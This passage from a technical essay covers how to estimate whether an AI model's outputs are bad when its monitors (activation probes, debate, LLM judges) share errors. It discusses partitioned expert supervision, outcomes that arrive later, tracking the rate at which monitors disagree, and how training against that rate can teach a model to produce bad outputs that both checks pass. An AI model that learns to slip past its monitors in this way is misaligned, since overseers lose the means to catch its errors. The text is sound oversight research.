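Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. An analysis that assumed independence typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Standard checks for shared errors identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time,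 and picked the two tests that shared no errors 50% to 65% of the time.

It helps to know in advance which methods share errors. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which adding the right correlations substantially improved estimates of test accuracy. Inferring the correlations as part of the analysis worked reasonably well in simple cases but often failed to reach an answer in complex ones. Language models are likely to be a complex case. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) says that their errors overlap because of shared training data, architectures and prompts, and don't fall into neat groups.

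Results with language models are discouraging too. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on false agreement between text verdicts. On film reviews, the measured rate exceeded that ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges, and neither Dawid and Skene's method nor weighting votes by accuracy recovered more than 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost through shared errors.

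### Experts who can only rule answers out

An expert who can't judge a whole output may still know that one answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that an illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such knowledge. Each question has a set of possible answers, with one specialist for each. The researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is the one in their field, and a "no" rules out that answer.

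A system that gives the right answer never chooses the one the specialist ruled out. A system that gives a wrong answer chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because it is equally likely to be any of the wrong answers. So if q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer,

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time is right 85% of the time.

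Each "no" carries much less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n × [1 + (K − 2) / accuracy] "no" replies, where K is the number of options. That is 3.4 times as many with four options and 85% accuracy, but 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Experts' mistakes are also magnified, because a one-percentage-point error in q changes the estimated accuracy by K − 1 points. The researchers generated the experts' replies from known answers, so their experiments don't show how often real specialists would rule out the right answer.

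The approach doesn't help with a choice between flag and pass, because an expert who can rule out one already knows the other is right. The firm could use it for narrower questions, such as which part of a valve would fail first, with one specialist for each part. The firm could then estimate how often the model answers such questions correctly when the probe and the debate disagree, but not whether the model is right about this valve.

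### Outcomes that arrive later

Some answers become known with time. The London breast-screening study used mammograms that were years old, so it could count the cancers that reviewers had dismissed. A developer can store each output with all its verdicts and recheck them when a valve fails or a customer reports an error. If the developer also stores the activations, it can test later probes on these failures.

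However, only outputs that someone uses have outcomes. If the firm never raises the pressure, it may never learn whether the analysis was right. A policy of withholding every disputed output therefore prevents the developer from finding out whether withholding was necessary. One solution is to use a random sample of disputed outputs where mistakes do little harm, such as on a test rig. In the running example, a sample of 300 would include about four bad outputs, which is enough to distinguish a 1% rate of bad outputs from 10%, but not from 2%.

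People also overlook some failures or blame them on something else, so the known count is usually too low. If a seal takes eight months to fail, the developer may have replaced both the model and the probe by then.

### Watching the disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is available immediately, and it can be a warning even when a single disagreement means little. If A and B normally disagree on 3% of outputs, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 300 disagreements, with a standard deviation of

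√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

A sample with 360 disagreements is 3.5 standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce that many about once in 3,000 samples. Any one of the 360 outputs is probably still good, but something has almost certainly changed.

Disagreements can increase without an increase in bad outputs. Only 38% of bad outputs cause a disagreement, so the share of outputs that are bad would have to rise from 0.1% to about 1.8% to add 60 disagreements. A rise in A's false-positive rate from 2% to 2.6% would have the same effect. The table shows how several changes would affect a million outputs if the methods' errors are independent.

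| Change | Disagreements | Outputs flagged by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,950 | 760 |
| Twice as many bad outputs | 30,300 | 1,320 |
| A catches only 40% of bad outputs | 30,110 | 480 |
| A flags 2.6% of good outputs | 35,820 | 820 |
| B breaks and passes everything | 20,780 | 0 |

The standard deviation is about 170 for disagreements and 28 for outputs that both methods flag, so a doubling of bad outputs would hardly show in the disagreements but would be obvious in the last column. With the correlated errors from the earlier example, both methods would normally flag about 4,300 outputs, and the extra 600 would still stand out. The developer should therefore track each verdict pattern separately and investigate falls as well as rises, since a broken method can make disagreements less common.

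A rise in disagreements can have many innocent causes:

- Users ask about new subjects, write in other languages or want longer outputs.
- A new version of the model writes differently, or its activations no longer resemble the ones the probe was trained on.
- A supplier updates the model that judges the debates, or someone changes a prompt or a threshold.
- A software error counts some outputs twice.
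- The sample contains many copies of similar requests. If outputs came in groups of ten with identical verdicts, the standard deviation would be 54 instead of 17, and 360 disagreements would be unremarkable.

The developer can narrow these down by keeping a fixed set of old outputs, with their activations, and rerunning both methods on it. If the methods now disagree more often on the old outputs too, the methods have changed. If they don't, the new outputs are different, and comparing the disagreement rate by subject, customer and model version will show which of them to audit.

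### Training against the signal

The disagreement rate stops being a useful warning if the developer trains the model to reduce it. This training rewards the model for producing fewer bad outputs, but also for producing bad outputs that both methods pass. If training changed the 380 disputed bad outputs in the running example so that both methods passed them, 440 bad outputs would get through instead of 60, and the lower disagreement rate would look like an improvement.

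The experiments with contradictory claims give some evidence of a similar effect. Gorbett and colleagues trained some probes on one claim from each pair and others on both. Training on both encourages consistent answers. In a test of whether one text follows from another, the consistency floor accounted for 46% of one probe type's false agreement after training on single claims, but only 21% after training on both. Shared flips rose from 24% to 47%. Across the two probe types and four datasets, the floor's share was smaller after training on both claims in seven of eight comparisons.

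Choosing the model version with the fewest disagreements creates a weaker form of the same pressure. A developer who trains a model on one method's verdicts should keep another method out of both the training and the choice of version. If the first method then flags fewer outputs while the second flags as many as before, the model may have learned to satisfy the first method without producing fewer bad outputs.
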